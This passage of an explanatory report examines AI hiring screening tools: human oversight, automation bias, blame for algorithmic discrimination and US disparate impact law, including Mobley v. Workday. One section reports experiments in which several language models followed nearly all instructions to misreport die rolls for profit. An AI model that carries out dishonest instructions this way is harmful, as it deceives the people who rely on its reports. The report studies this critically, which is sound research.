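| Complete bias toward the other group | 0% | 9% |

For low-paid jobs, participants chose more White candidates 85% of the time when the AI always favored them, and 14% of the time when it never did.

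This is strong evidence that reviewers can pass on a tool's bias, but weaker evidence that they would accept a bad recommendation. The four qualified candidates were about equally good and the AI never recommended the unqualified one, so following it was a reasonable way to break a tie. The participants came from an online panel rather than from recruiting departments, although hiring experience made no significant difference to their choices.

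They also had little chance of noticing the bias. A fair tool that picked two of four equal candidates at random would pick both White candidates one time in six. The probability of it doing so for five jobs in a row would be:

(1/6)⁵ ≈ 0.00013, or about 1 in 7,800

Someone who compared shortlists across many jobs could detect such a pattern, but someone who reviewed a single shortlist could not.

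Wilson and colleagues also looked for ways to reduce the effect. Before screening, some participants took an implicit association test, which measured how quickly they linked racial groups with high or low status. These participants were about 13% more likely to go against racial stereotypes, for example by choosing Black candidates for well-paid jobs. But no individual comparison was statistically significant, and the researchers report no significant effect on how closely people followed the AI.

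Skepticism helped only in some cases. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by an average of 4 percentage points when the tool's complete bias matched a common stereotype, but by 49 points when it went against one. This exploratory analysis suggests that reviewers can follow the tool while believing they are ignoring it.

The employer's software can make agreement easier still. If the payroll recruiter can accept a recommendation with one click but must write an explanation to override it, she has a reason to accept when she is unsure. Surati and colleagues suggest having recruiters explain their own reasoning before they see the AI's output, which would make agreement take as much thought as disagreement. They haven't tested whether this works.

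### What the shortlist does to the choice

A tool can influence reviewers through which candidates it shows them, even if it gives no scores. In an earlier experiment, reported in *What You See Is What You Get?* (2019), Peng, Nushi and colleagues asked more than 4,900 online participants to choose and rank four of eight fictional candidates to recommend to a friend. The candidates for each of 14 occupations had similar profiles, and the researchers assigned men's and women's names at random. In the main sets of shortlists, 25%, 50% or 75% of the candidates were women.

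With balanced shortlists, participants showed no significant preference for either sex in most occupations. They gave women 50% of the plumber places, although only 3.5% of real plumbers were women. For software engineers and several other occupations, the share of women chosen also matched their share of the shortlist when it was 25% or 75% female.

Peng and colleagues count this as unbiased, and it is fair to the people on the shortlist. But an even-handed reviewer passes on any imbalance the tool has created. If the tool shortlists two women and six men, a reviewer who chooses four of them without regard to sex will choose one woman on average.

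Balanced shortlists didn't remove every preference. Women got 60% of the places for obstetrician-gynecologists and 58% for nannies. When most of the candidates were women, male participants favored men as urologists and dermatologists, but almost nobody mentioned gender as a reason. Participants cited experience and education, which the researchers had made equal across candidates. A reviewer's written explanation can therefore be as misleading as a language model's. The experiment didn't use a real AI tool, and recommending a doctor to a friend differs from hiring one.

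Reviewers may do better if they can look beyond the tool's shortlist. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) examined 58,765 recruiting assignments at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Recruiters there search more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, an AI system has suggested candidates first, and recruiters can consider or skip its suggestions before doing their own search. The AI's lists were less fair to both sexes than the recruiters' own searches. The fairest results came when recruiters considered the suggestions and then searched for more people.

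This is the best evidence here that human involvement can reduce a tool's bias. The recruiters probably didn't do this by deliberately balancing the sexes, because the system hid candidates' names, photos and gender. But they chose when to use the AI, partly according to how difficult a job seemed, so the assignments being compared may have differed in other ways. Kaya works at Jobindex, which doesn't know whom employers eventually hired. Unlike the payroll recruiter, the recruiters could also find people the AI had left out.

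### When managers overrule a test

Giving reviewers more freedom to disagree can make hiring worse. The main evidence comes from *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018), which studied 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service work similar to data entry or call-center jobs. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green (most promising), yellow or red (least promising), but let managers hire whomever they preferred. Employees hired after the firms introduced the test stayed about 25% longer.

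Hoffman and colleagues then compared 445 managers by how often they overruled the test. They counted an exception for every unhired applicant with a better color than someone the manager hired, and divided the total by the largest number possible. Suppose ten green and five yellow applicants compete for four jobs, and the manager hires three greens and one yellow. The yellow was hired ahead of seven greens, which makes seven exceptions. Hiring four yellows would have made 4 × 10, or 40:

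Exception rate = 7 ÷ 40 = 17.5%

The average rate was 22%. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those whose rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time. The median employee stayed 99 days, so the difference was about six days.

Managers who overruled the test don't seem to have seen strengths that it missed, since the people they hired as exceptions didn't stay longer than those they passed over. Among applicants who were passed over but hired in a later month, greens stayed 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and yellows stayed 12% longer. Greens also stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but this difference could be chance. In the firms that recorded output, managers who made more exceptions didn't hire more productive people.

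The firms didn't assign managers at random. Hoffman and colleagues also couldn't see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been second choices hired after a green applicant declined. But the result held when they looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as hires. A manager's judgment may be more useful in complex jobs. The study measured how long people stayed, so it can't show whether overrides made hiring more or less discriminatory.

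These results are compatible with Wilson and colleagues' experiment, because reviewers can follow a tool when its bias is hard to notice and overrule it when it is right. The override rate alone is therefore a poor measure of review. If a recruiter overrides 2% of recommendations, the tool may be very good or she may not be reading the applications. If she overrides 30%, she may be correcting the tool's bias or adding her own. Some recruiters told Surati and colleagues that they now distrust polished résumés and rely instead on "vibe checks" and cultural fit, which prejudice can easily influence.

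### Responsibility without control

A reviewer who can't correct a tool may still take the blame for its mistakes. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Operators made it worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, and managers had ignored persistent problems with the filters. Blaming only the operators left out the people who had designed the controls and run the plant.

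The payroll recruiter could end up in a similar position. If someone discovers that excellent women were half as likely as excellent men to get an interview, the employer can point out that she approved every interview. But she didn't choose the tool or decide to see only 50 applications. The recruiter who moved candidates on "almost blindly" described herself as "still the responsible one." Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people this responsibility without the ability to prevent harm.

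People can also shift blame the other way, excusing an employer because a machine made the decision. An employer could encourage both reactions by telling applicants that its software is objective and telling regulators that a recruiter decides. Both reactions draw attention away from the managers who bought the tool and set the cut-off.

Elish bases her argument on case studies, which can't show how often this happens. Her cases are also accidents that attracted reporters and investigators. A wrongful rejection usually goes unnoticed, so most recruiters may never be blamed for one.

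### What effective review requires

The reviewer needs to see some of the applications the tool rejected. In the payroll example, the recruiter could read a random 200 of the 950 rejected applications without seeing their scores. At a minute each, this would take a little over three hours. On average, she would find about seven excellent women and four excellent men, and could interview them.

One sample this small couldn't establish bias, but over ten similar jobs she would find about 74 excellent women and 42 excellent men. Equal numbers had applied, so chance would rarely produce such a difference. She would still miss almost four-fifths of the excellent applicants the tool had rejected, so the employer would need to use her findings to correct the tool. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight and distinguish it from real-time oversight of individual decisions.

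Someone therefore needs the authority to change the cut-off or stop using the tool, as well as to advance a rejected applicant. Hoffman and colleagues' results are a reason to limit individual exceptions. Roy and colleagues suggest letting recruiters assess applicants but allowing only designated administrators to waive a requirement. Recruiters should still be able to correct factual errors without an administrator's permission. For example, a recruiter who adds a payroll certificate that the parser missed isn't waiving a requirement.

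Reviewers also need enough time. A recruiter with ten minutes for 50 applications can spend only 12 seconds on each. But more time may not solve the problem, since participants in Wilson and colleagues' study had about a minute for each qualified candidate and still followed the AI closely.

Finally, the employer needs to record when reviewers agree with the tool as well as when they override it, and what they thought of each applicant before seeing the score. It can then check, as Hoffman and colleagues did, whether people hired through overrides do better than those passed over. It should also compare overrides by group. Suppose recruiters read applications from equally qualified men and women whom the tool rejected. If they overturn 10% of the men's rejections but only 4% of the women's, the review is adding to the tool's bias.

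## Whether using a machine reduces blame

Critics who say that employers use software to escape blame are making three claims: that observers blame an employer less when software discriminates, that managers behave worse when they can hand a decision to a machine, and that employers adopt screening tools in order to escape blame. Experiments partly support the first two, but there is no comparable evidence for the third.

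### Outrage at software and at people

The main evidence on blame comes from eight studies of hiring discrimination in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022). Bigman and colleagues predicted an algorithmic outrage deficit, meaning people are less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm commits it than when a person does.

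In the central experiment, 770 people in the United States read about an invented technology company that hired almost no women as software engineers, although many had applied. An audit had traced the problem to the first stage of screening, which rated applicants from one to five stars and systematically rated women lower. Some participants read that a human resources specialist rated the applicants, and others that a self-learning algorithm did. They rated how angry, outraged and disgusted they were by the discrimination. On a scale from 0 to 100, their outrage averaged 73.4 when the specialist rated applicants and 61.1 when the algorithm did, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations.

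The researchers think this is because people see algorithms as less prejudiced. Participants rated the specialist's prejudice at 74.7 and the algorithm's at 59.4. Each extra point of perceived prejudice went with 0.85 points more outrage, so the difference in perceived prejudice would predict an outrage gap of:

(74.7 − 59.4) × 0.85 ≈ 13.0 points

The actual gap was 12.3 points, so perceived prejudice could account for all of it. But this correlation can't establish the cause, because participants who were angrier for some other reason may also have judged the culprit more harshly.

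The basic finding has held up fairly well. Bigman and colleagues found it again in five more experiments on race, age and sex discrimination, with differences of 0.26 to 0.80 standard deviations. The smallest difference came from the largest sample, 1,503 people recruited to resemble the British population, and was clear among men but only borderline among women.

The first 240 participants in the central experiment didn't produce a significant result, and the researchers then recruited more. This is one reason for caution, because adding participants until a result becomes significant makes false positives more likely. However, the researchers publicly registered the plan to recruit more before doing so, and the final result was too strong for this to be a likely explanation.

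### Judgments of the company

Outrage at a screening decision is different from blame for the employer, and the evidence that employers benefit is weaker. This table gives average ratings from four of the experiments, all on scales from 0 to 100.

| | Algorithm | Human specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage at the discrimination | 61.1 | 73.4 |
| Outrage at the company before learning of the discrimination | 23.6 | 11.4 |
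| Outrage at the company after learning of it | 64.5 | 60.2 |
| Blame, anger and wish to punish the company | 54.4 | 59.7 |
| Agreement that the company is liable for intentional discrimination | 49.1 | 66.6 |

The second and third rows come from an experiment with 458 people. Before the news of discrimination, participants were already angrier at the company that used an algorithm, apparently because some disliked automated screening in itself. The news then raised outrage by 40.9 points at that company and by 48.7 points at the one that used a specialist. Bigman and colleagues count the smaller increase as support for their theory. But a company's reputation depends on how angry people end up, and by that measure using an algorithm gave the company no protection in this experiment. Participants ended up slightly angrier at it than at the company that used a specialist, though this difference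 could be chance.

The fourth row comes from an experiment in which 211 people each judged two companies side by side, which may have made the difference between the companies more noticeable. The row covers only the participants who read about discrimination, and they blamed the company that used an algorithm about 5 points less than the other company. The remaining participants read about companies that hired unusually many women, and they gave the company that used an algorithm about 9 points less credit. An employer that automates its screening could therefore lose more credit for good results than it avoids in blame for bad ones.

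In another experiment, 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies imagined that their own employer had discriminated against women. On a seven-point scale, their outrage averaged 6.16 when an algorithm was responsible and 6.60 when a person was. The difference was larger among those who said they knew more about AI, so ignorance of the technology doesn't explain it. But there was no significant difference between the two cases in how strongly they wanted the company to apologize, carry out an audit and try to hire more women.

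The largest gap in the table concerns legal liability. The researchers told 225 men in the United States and Canada that women were suing the company and that the claim required proof of intentional prejudice. If nobody at the company seems to have intended the discrimination, a lower rating is a reasonable answer. The result therefore doesn't establish that jurors would let employers off if software made the decision. The experiment didn't ask about disparate impact claims, which don't require intent.

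### The role of perceived prejudice

If people blame algorithms less because algorithms seem unprejudiced, that leniency should disappear when an algorithm is linked to prejudiced people. Bigman and colleagues tested this with 783 people who read about discrimination at Amazon. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 5.85 when a human discriminated and 5.52 when an algorithm did, with no further description. Outrage at the algorithm was 5.83 when participants learned that it came from a company known for treating women badly, and 4.96 when the company was run by women and paid men and women equally.

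Using a tool may therefore not protect an employer from blame if the public associates the tool's vendor with prejudice. A vendor with a good reputation may provide a lot of protection, even though applicants suffer the same discrimination. The researchers acknowledge that participants may instead have been reacting to how the vendor treated its own staff.

In a further test, the researchers gave 737 people one of two descriptions of an algorithm that discriminated against women. One presented it as a mathematical tool, the other as something like a person, with its own tastes and opinions. The researchers predicted that the humanlike description would raise both perceived prejudice and outrage. It raised perceived prejudice from 46.4 to 59.8 but did not raise outrage, which was 52.1 for the mathematical tool and 51.8 for the humanlike algorithm.

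Bigman and colleagues suggest that people also forgive a humanlike machine more readily, and that the two effects canceled out. That would fit the data, but they proposed it only after their prediction had failed. The result is a reason to doubt that perceived prejudice fully explains the outrage deficit.

All of these experiments used vignettes, short invented stories that participants read and rated for a small payment. A real case may involve named victims, months of news coverage and a company that defends itself badly. The participants also knew that discrimination had occurred, which many people would not notice in practice. In *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), about 60% of people who received biased recommendations about job applicants failed to notice the bias.

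### Later experiments on blame

Experiments published since 2024 have had mixed results, and none exactly replicates the original. The strongest evidence against an outrage deficit that protects organizations comes from *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered survey of 2,483 people in the Netherlands. Participants held public organizations just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by a person.

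But participants held the organization more responsible when it had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside company had. Many employers get their hiring tools from vendors, which might reduce their blame even if automation alone does not. People may judge private employers differently from public services, though, and it would take a similar experiment on hiring to find out.

Tao, Wan and Wen (2025), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness*, found the opposite overall result. Their 1,098 Chinese participants assigned less blame for errors when AI made or assisted the decision. The results could conflict because the two studies took place in different countries, or because this one concerned errors in general rather than discrimination.

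Sharing a decision may reduce blame, whether it is shared with a machine or another person. *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) describes experiments with scenarios about courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare. People thought a biased decision-maker was less responsible if AI had contributed to the decision, but advice from another person reduced perceived responsibility by about as much. If that is right, taking advice from a recruitment consultant could reduce an employer's blame by a similar amount.

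Applicants may be less inclined to complain if software rejects them. According to *For Me or Against Me?*, people reacted less negatively to an unfavorable decision from AI than to one from a person, because they thought the AI was fairer. The decisions in that research weren't necessarily discriminatory. But an applicant who assumes that software is fair may never ask whether it discriminated, which would protect an employer more than if people learned of the discrimination but were less outraged by it.

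Explaining how bias gets into software doesn't seem to make people more critical of it. *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) asked 716 people about a hiring algorithm that discriminated against Black applicants. Most thought it unfair, and explaining that such algorithms learn from biased human decisions made little or no difference to their views. Information about past injustice in hiring made White participants more negative about the algorithm but made participants from racial minorities more positive. The researchers suggest that hearing about biased people may make an algorithm look objective by comparison. The study had no human wrongdoer for comparison, so it can't show whether participants would have judged a person more harshly.

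### When a person and a machine share the work

Most experiments on the outrage deficit compare an algorithm with a person doing the same job. In many hiring processes the two work together, and people may then put more of the blame on the person. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with about 1,800 people. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loan applications with either an AI system or a human colleague. The team had done something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants, but nothing indicated which member was at fault. Participants divided the responsibility on a slider, where 100 meant the employee was fully responsible.

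In one of the discrimination scenarios, participants assigned the employee 64.1 points of responsibility when the employee's partner was an AI system and 55.1 when it was a person. When they imagined themselves as the employee, they assigned themselves 55.6 points with an AI partner and 45.3 with a human one. So people accepted more responsibility when their partner was a machine, even though they could have blamed it.

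The researchers attribute the effect to people's belief that an AI system has less freedom to act than its human partner. In the experiment that measured perceived autonomy, it accounted for a little under half of the effect. The researchers didn't register the studies in advance, and none of the studies was about hiring.

These results are consistent with the outrage deficit. People may think a machine deserves less blame than a person, which leaves more blame for the human when the two work as a team. Participants could only use the slider to divide responsibility between the human and the machine, so they couldn't blame the bank for designing the process or choosing the software. If people judge the payroll office in the same way, the recruiter will become the moral crumple zone. The experiments can't show whether her employer would get more or less blame.

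Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault for accidents involving generative AI, such as the loss of a company's data. The jurors could blame the victim, the company that ran the AI system, the person who used it, or the system itself. Of the 190 participants in the main analysis, 36% gave the system some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system can't bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

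One juror originally gave 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. After reassigning the system's share, the juror gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%. The company would have had 55% if it had absorbed the system's whole share. In 71 of the 97 cases where someone had blamed the system, at least part of its share went to the victim or the user.

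That figure overstates the shift. A juror who kept the other three shares in proportion would have given the victim 12%, the company 47% and the user 41%, and this would still have counted as a shift. Only 26 of 95 cases (27%) shifted more to the victim or user than proportional scaling would.

In hiring, the vendor is often in the position of the company that runs the system, and the employer in the position of the user. Some of the blame that people first put on a screening tool could therefore shift to the employer. Much blame seems less likely to shift to a rejected applicant, who has usually only applied.

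### Cheating through a machine

Using a machine might also make a manager behave worse, whatever observers think. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a standard measure of cheating. Participants saw the results of ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they had seen. Some reported the results themselves, and others had a machine do it.

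The researchers varied how people instructed the machine. Some wrote a rule for each number on the die, such as "if the die shows 2, report 2." Others chose a set of example reports for the machine to learn from, either honest, partly dishonest or entirely dishonest. The last group set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit." The results were very similar in two experiments with about 1,400 people in total.

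| How the results were reported | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| By the participant | about 95% |
| By a machine following the participant's rules | about 75% |
| By a machine trained on examples the participant picked | about 50% |
| By a machine given a goal on the dial | about 15% |

Turning a dial toward profit can feel less dishonest than writing a dishonest rule, because the person can leave the lying to the machine instead of spelling it out. The format may have exaggerated the difference in honesty, because only one of the dial's seven settings put accuracy entirely first. But the difference remained when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of counting honest participants.

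Something similar could plausibly happen in hiring. A manager who writes a rule to reject women over 55 has to admit to herself what she is doing. If she asks a language model for "energetic people who will fit our culture," she may get a similar result without mentioning age or sex. The experiments suggest that some people who would refuse to write the rule would be comfortable making the vague request.

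But hiring differs from the die-roll task, in which participants knew the true result and gained directly by misreporting it. A manager who asks for cultural fit may not realize whom the request will exclude, and she gains nothing if the tool rejects the best applicants. Managers could also give recruiters vague instructions long before they had software, but the first two experiments had no human assistants, so they can't show whether people would have cheated as much by giving the same vague goals to a person.

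In a further experiment that did compare machines with people, Köbis and colleagues had 390 participants write instructions in ordinary language for both a language model and a human assistant. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and this share did not differ significantly between the two. Of the experiments, this one most closely resembles a recruiter using a chatbot, and it gives no reason to think she would ask a chatbot for anything worse than she would ask of a colleague.

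GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 98% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, and Llama 3.3 followed 79%. Human assistants were much more likely than the models to refuse and report honestly, although they were paid to comply. The best safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the instructions, but even this didn't stop every model from cheating. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

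The finding about obedience probably matters more for hiring than the finding about dials. An employer that wants to exclude older applicants normally needs recruiters to cooperate, and any of them could refuse or report it. A model that follows the instruction removes this obstacle, but the employer then has to put the instruction in writing, where an investigator might find it.

### Discrimination when the reason is unclear

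A vague goal helps people hide dishonesty from themselves. A complicated hiring decision might similarly help them hide discrimination from themselves, because they can always find another reason to prefer one applicant. Barron, Ditlmann and colleagues (2024) tested this in a laboratory experiment that involved no software, reported in *Explicit and Implicit Belief-Based Gender Discrimination*.

Eighty people took tests on logic, general knowledge and word searches. Another 240 people then acted as employers and made nine choices between pairs of these candidates. They saw each candidate's sex and whether the candidate had a certificate for scoring in the top 30% on the general knowledge or word-search test. They earned €6 if they chose the candidate who had done better on the logic test. Women hadn't done worse than men on the logic test.

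When a man and a woman had the same certificate, an employer who chose the man could hardly have had any reason except his sex. Employers still chose the man 57% of the time. When their certificates differed, an employer could claim to be choosing the better one, and employers chose the man 58% of the time. So being able to hide the motive barely changed the overall level of discrimination.

Ambiguity about motive did change some employers' choices. About 13% of employers favored women when the certificates were the same, but this group favored men overall when the certificates differed. Barron and colleagues estimate that 4% to 8% of all employers discriminated against women only when their motive was unclear. About 26% discriminated against women openly. This evidence suggests that ambiguity makes discrimination easier for a small minority of employers, while most of those who discriminate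 do so even when their motive is clear.

Employers also seemed to adjust their opinion of a certificate according to who had it. They tended to consider the man's certificate more valuable, whether it was for knowledge or word searches.

A screening tool with fixed criteria could prevent this. Suppose the payroll tool gives an accounting certificate 10 points and a software certificate 8. A man with the accounting certificate will beat a woman with the software certificate, but if they swap certificates, the woman will win. A recruiter could find a reason to choose the man both times. The protection disappears if the employer can change the points after seeing who applied, or if a language model reweighs the certificates for each applicant.

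### Why employers adopt screening tools

None of these experiments can show why employers buy screening tools, because the participants weren't employers deciding whether to buy one. The research on blame and delegation contains no direct evidence that employers adopt the tools to escape responsibility. Bigman and colleagues remark that blaming an algorithm could protect a company's reputation. That would give employers an incentive to adopt one, but it doesn't show that any employer has done so for that reason.

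Researchers usually give more ordinary reasons for the use of hiring algorithms. *Gender equity in hiring* attributes their spread largely to their efficiency. In support, it cites an analysis in which combining information about applicants by formula predicted job performance over 50% better than combining it by human judgment. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach note that such tools often come with a promise of speed, efficiency and freedom from human bias. Both accounts fit the number of applications large employers receive and the pressure to adopt AI that recruiters described to Surati and colleagues.

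These accounts don't rule out that some employers wanted a scapegoat, since those employers would be unlikely to say so. Better evidence could come from internal emails, or from sales material in which a vendor promises protection from complaints. Adoption patterns alone would be hard to interpret. If employers were more likely to buy a tool after a discrimination lawsuit, some might be trying to avoid blame and others to discriminate less.

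An employer's response to finding bias in a tool would be more revealing. An employer that hides the results and keeps using the tool may be using it to avoid responsibility, whatever its reason for buying it, while one that corrects or drops the tool probably isn't. Some auditors interviewed in New York described clients that had paid for a bias audit and then declined to publish it. This is evidence that some employers avoid scrutiny, but not that they bought the software to discriminate, which would be masking, or to have something to blame.

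### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that nobody may deserve the blame for what a learning machine does. Nyilasy and colleagues trace the idea of a "responsibility gap" to a 2004 paper by the philosopher Andreas Matthias. The argument starts from the principle that people are responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee and control it. A machine that learns from data can develop behavior that neither its maker nor its user could foresee or control. The machine isn't a moral agent, so it can't be responsible either, and it follows that nobody is responsible for some of the harm it causes.

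The argument would excuse the payroll employer if its tool learned to mark down résumés that mention a women's professional network, because nobody wrote that rule and perhaps nobody could have predicted that the tool would penalize that phrase.

The usual reply is that the employer still chose the tool, set the cut-off and decided each month to keep using the software. It also didn't need to predict the phrase, only to know that a model trained on past hiring might penalize women, which has been common knowledge at least since the reports about Amazon's model. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on AI and culpability, traces this foreseeable risk to the vendor's design choices, but adds that employers who adopt such a tool keep their own duty to make sure their hiring doesn't discriminate.

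The case for blaming an employer is strongest once it has had a chance to find the problem. Suppose an employer tests a screening tool carefully before buying it and finds no disparity. Six months later, its records show that women pass at 0.72 times the rate of men, and it does nothing. The employer has a reasonable excuse for the first six months, but not for continuing to use the tool unchanged after that.

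A comparison with recruiters also weakens the argument for a gap. An employer can't see inside a recruiter's mind or predict all her decisions, yet few people would say it isn't responsible for them. Nguyen and colleagues point out that companies generally can't escape liability by citing an employee's independent judgment, and make a case for treating AI systems the same way. The comparison isn't perfect, because software can't take part of the blame as a prejudiced recruiter can. People have to assign all of it to someone else.

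The reply is weaker when the employer had little control. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that the law assumes employers control hiring from start to finish, although many now depend on models they didn't train and can't inspect. A large employer could insist on testing a tool before signing the contract, but a small one may lack the bargaining power, and with 20 applicants a year it would have too little data to detect a disparity.

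In such a case, the small employer may not deserve blame, but it can still have a duty to put things right. A shop that unknowingly sells a faulty kettle owes the customer a refund, even though it did nothing wrong. Similarly, an employer that learns its tool was biased could owe the rejected applicants a fresh review.

The vendor will often be more to blame than a small employer, because it built the model and can test it on many clients' applicants. Nyilasy and colleagues also mention "responsibility abundance," the philosopher Maximilian Kiener's term for cases in which several people could be held responsible. This describes most hiring better than a responsibility gap does, because the vendor trained the model, the employer set the cut-off and the recruiter approved the shortlist. Each can truthfully point to something another party did, and the applicant may have no way to find out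 whose choice kept her from getting an interview.

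## Who is legally liable when a tool discriminates

US law can hold an employer liable for a discriminatory screening tool even if nobody there deserves much blame, because a disparate impact claim, unlike a disparate treatment claim, doesn't require proof that someone meant to discriminate. It is less clear whether the vendor is liable too, which is the main legal question in *Mobley v. Workday*.

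### The steps of a disparate impact claim

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination by race, color, religion, sex and national origin. The Supreme Court first recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), when it held that Title VII covers the consequences of an employer's practices as well as the motives behind them. The power company in that case required diplomas and test scores for jobs that people without them did well. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991.

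Suppose a woman sues the payroll employer after its tool passes 200 of 800 men and 72 of 400 women. She first has to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity, such as rejecting everyone who scored below 50. A general claim that the hiring is biased is too vague. If the parts of the process can't be separated for analysis, Title VII lets her treat the whole process as one practice, which could help when several vendors' components interact. The Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that she can also challenge the screening stage alone, even if the employer evened out the numbers later.

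Next she has to prove the disparity and connect it to the practice. Women passed at 0.72 times the rate of men, and with this many applicants, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. It could support this with evidence that the scores are valid, but not with a vendor's assurance that its product finds talented people.

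Even if the employer proves this, she can win by showing that another practice would meet its needs with less disparity and that it refused to adopt it. Software should make this easier to show, because an expert with access to it can rerun the same applications with a different cut-off or model. But the two sides may still disagree about what counts as meeting the employer's needs. In Li and colleagues' simulation, the model that gave credit for uncertainty selected far more Black and Hispanic applicants than the conventional model did, but a somewhat smaller share of the applicants it selected would have been hired. Lawyers for the two sides would disagree about whether that made the model worse or left it nearly as good.

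Age claims are easier for employers to defeat. Under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), which protects people aged 40 and over, an employer needs to prove only that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. It doesn't have to adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

Intent still affects what an applicant can win. Under Title VII, an applicant who wins a disparate impact claim can recover lost pay and obtain a court order to change the practice, but compensation for distress and punitive damages are available only for intentional discrimination.

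### Why buying the tool doesn't protect the employer

An employer that uses a purchased tool to reject applicants is still the one rejecting them, so these steps apply no matter who wrote the software. The Supreme Court remarked in 1978 that an employer can't avoid its responsibilities by delegating discriminatory programs to "corporate shells." Judge Rita Lin quoted that remark in the main ruling so far on vendors' liability, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024).

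An employer that didn't know a tool was biased would have a good defense to a disparate treatment claim, but ignorance is no defense to a disparate impact claim. The employer may be able to recover its losses from the vendor. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, notes that contracts between vendors and employers already divide this kind of legal risk. These contracts determine who ultimately pays, but a small employer may have to accept the vendor's terms.

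### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform without getting one. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. Each employer had dealt with at most a few of his applications, while Workday's software had handled all of them.

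Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it. Mobley had argued that Workday was an employment agency, but Lin found too little to suggest that it procured employees for anyone, according to Law and the Workplace (2024). He also hadn't specified whether the tools applied the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or both.

In his second complaint, Mobley added the argument that Workday was the employers' agent, meaning that it acted on their behalf and under their control. Title VII, the ADEA and the Americans with Disabilities Act all define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024, Judge Lin held that a vendor can be directly liable as an agent if employers delegate to it a function they traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants.

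Lin contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet program. If an employer sorts people by birth date in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker isn't its agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Mobley had alleged that Workday's software did take part, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. He cited a rejection that arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. Lin saw nothing in the statutes that distinguished delegating to software from delegating to a person.

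At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday about a vendor that deliberately builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges and sells it to employers that don't know what it does. Workday's lawyer conceded that an intentional discrimination claim against an employer could succeed only if the employer knew. Lin concluded that unless the vendor could be liable as the employers' agent, apparently nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination. This is a good argument for covering vendors, although the employers could still be liable for disparate impact.

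Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination. He had argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but knowing about those effects doesn't prove that it intended them. Lin left him free to ask to restore these claims if evidence of intent emerged, but she dismissed the employment agency theory for good.

The disparate impact claims survived partly because of how often employers had rejected Mobley. That was enough to begin a case, but it would be weak evidence at trial. Suppose a qualified applicant has a 2% chance of an interview each time he applies, with no discrimination at all. The probability of 100 rejections in a row is:

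0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

With a 5% chance each time, the probability falls to 0.006. Long runs of rejections are more common than this simple calculation suggests, because a weakness in someone's résumé can count against them everywhere.

### The age collective and the later rulings

Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action. People have to opt in to a collective action, whereas a class action can cover everyone who fits its definition unless they opt out. This collective is open to people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020. Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application without recommending them, and either passed the result to the employer or rejected them automatically. Applicants whom an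 employer rejected using only its own criteria don't qualify.

Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) described the standard Mobley had to meet as a "low bar." Lin only had to decide whether Mobley had made substantial allegations of a shared policy. The ruling's immediate effect was that other applicants could be told about the case and join it.

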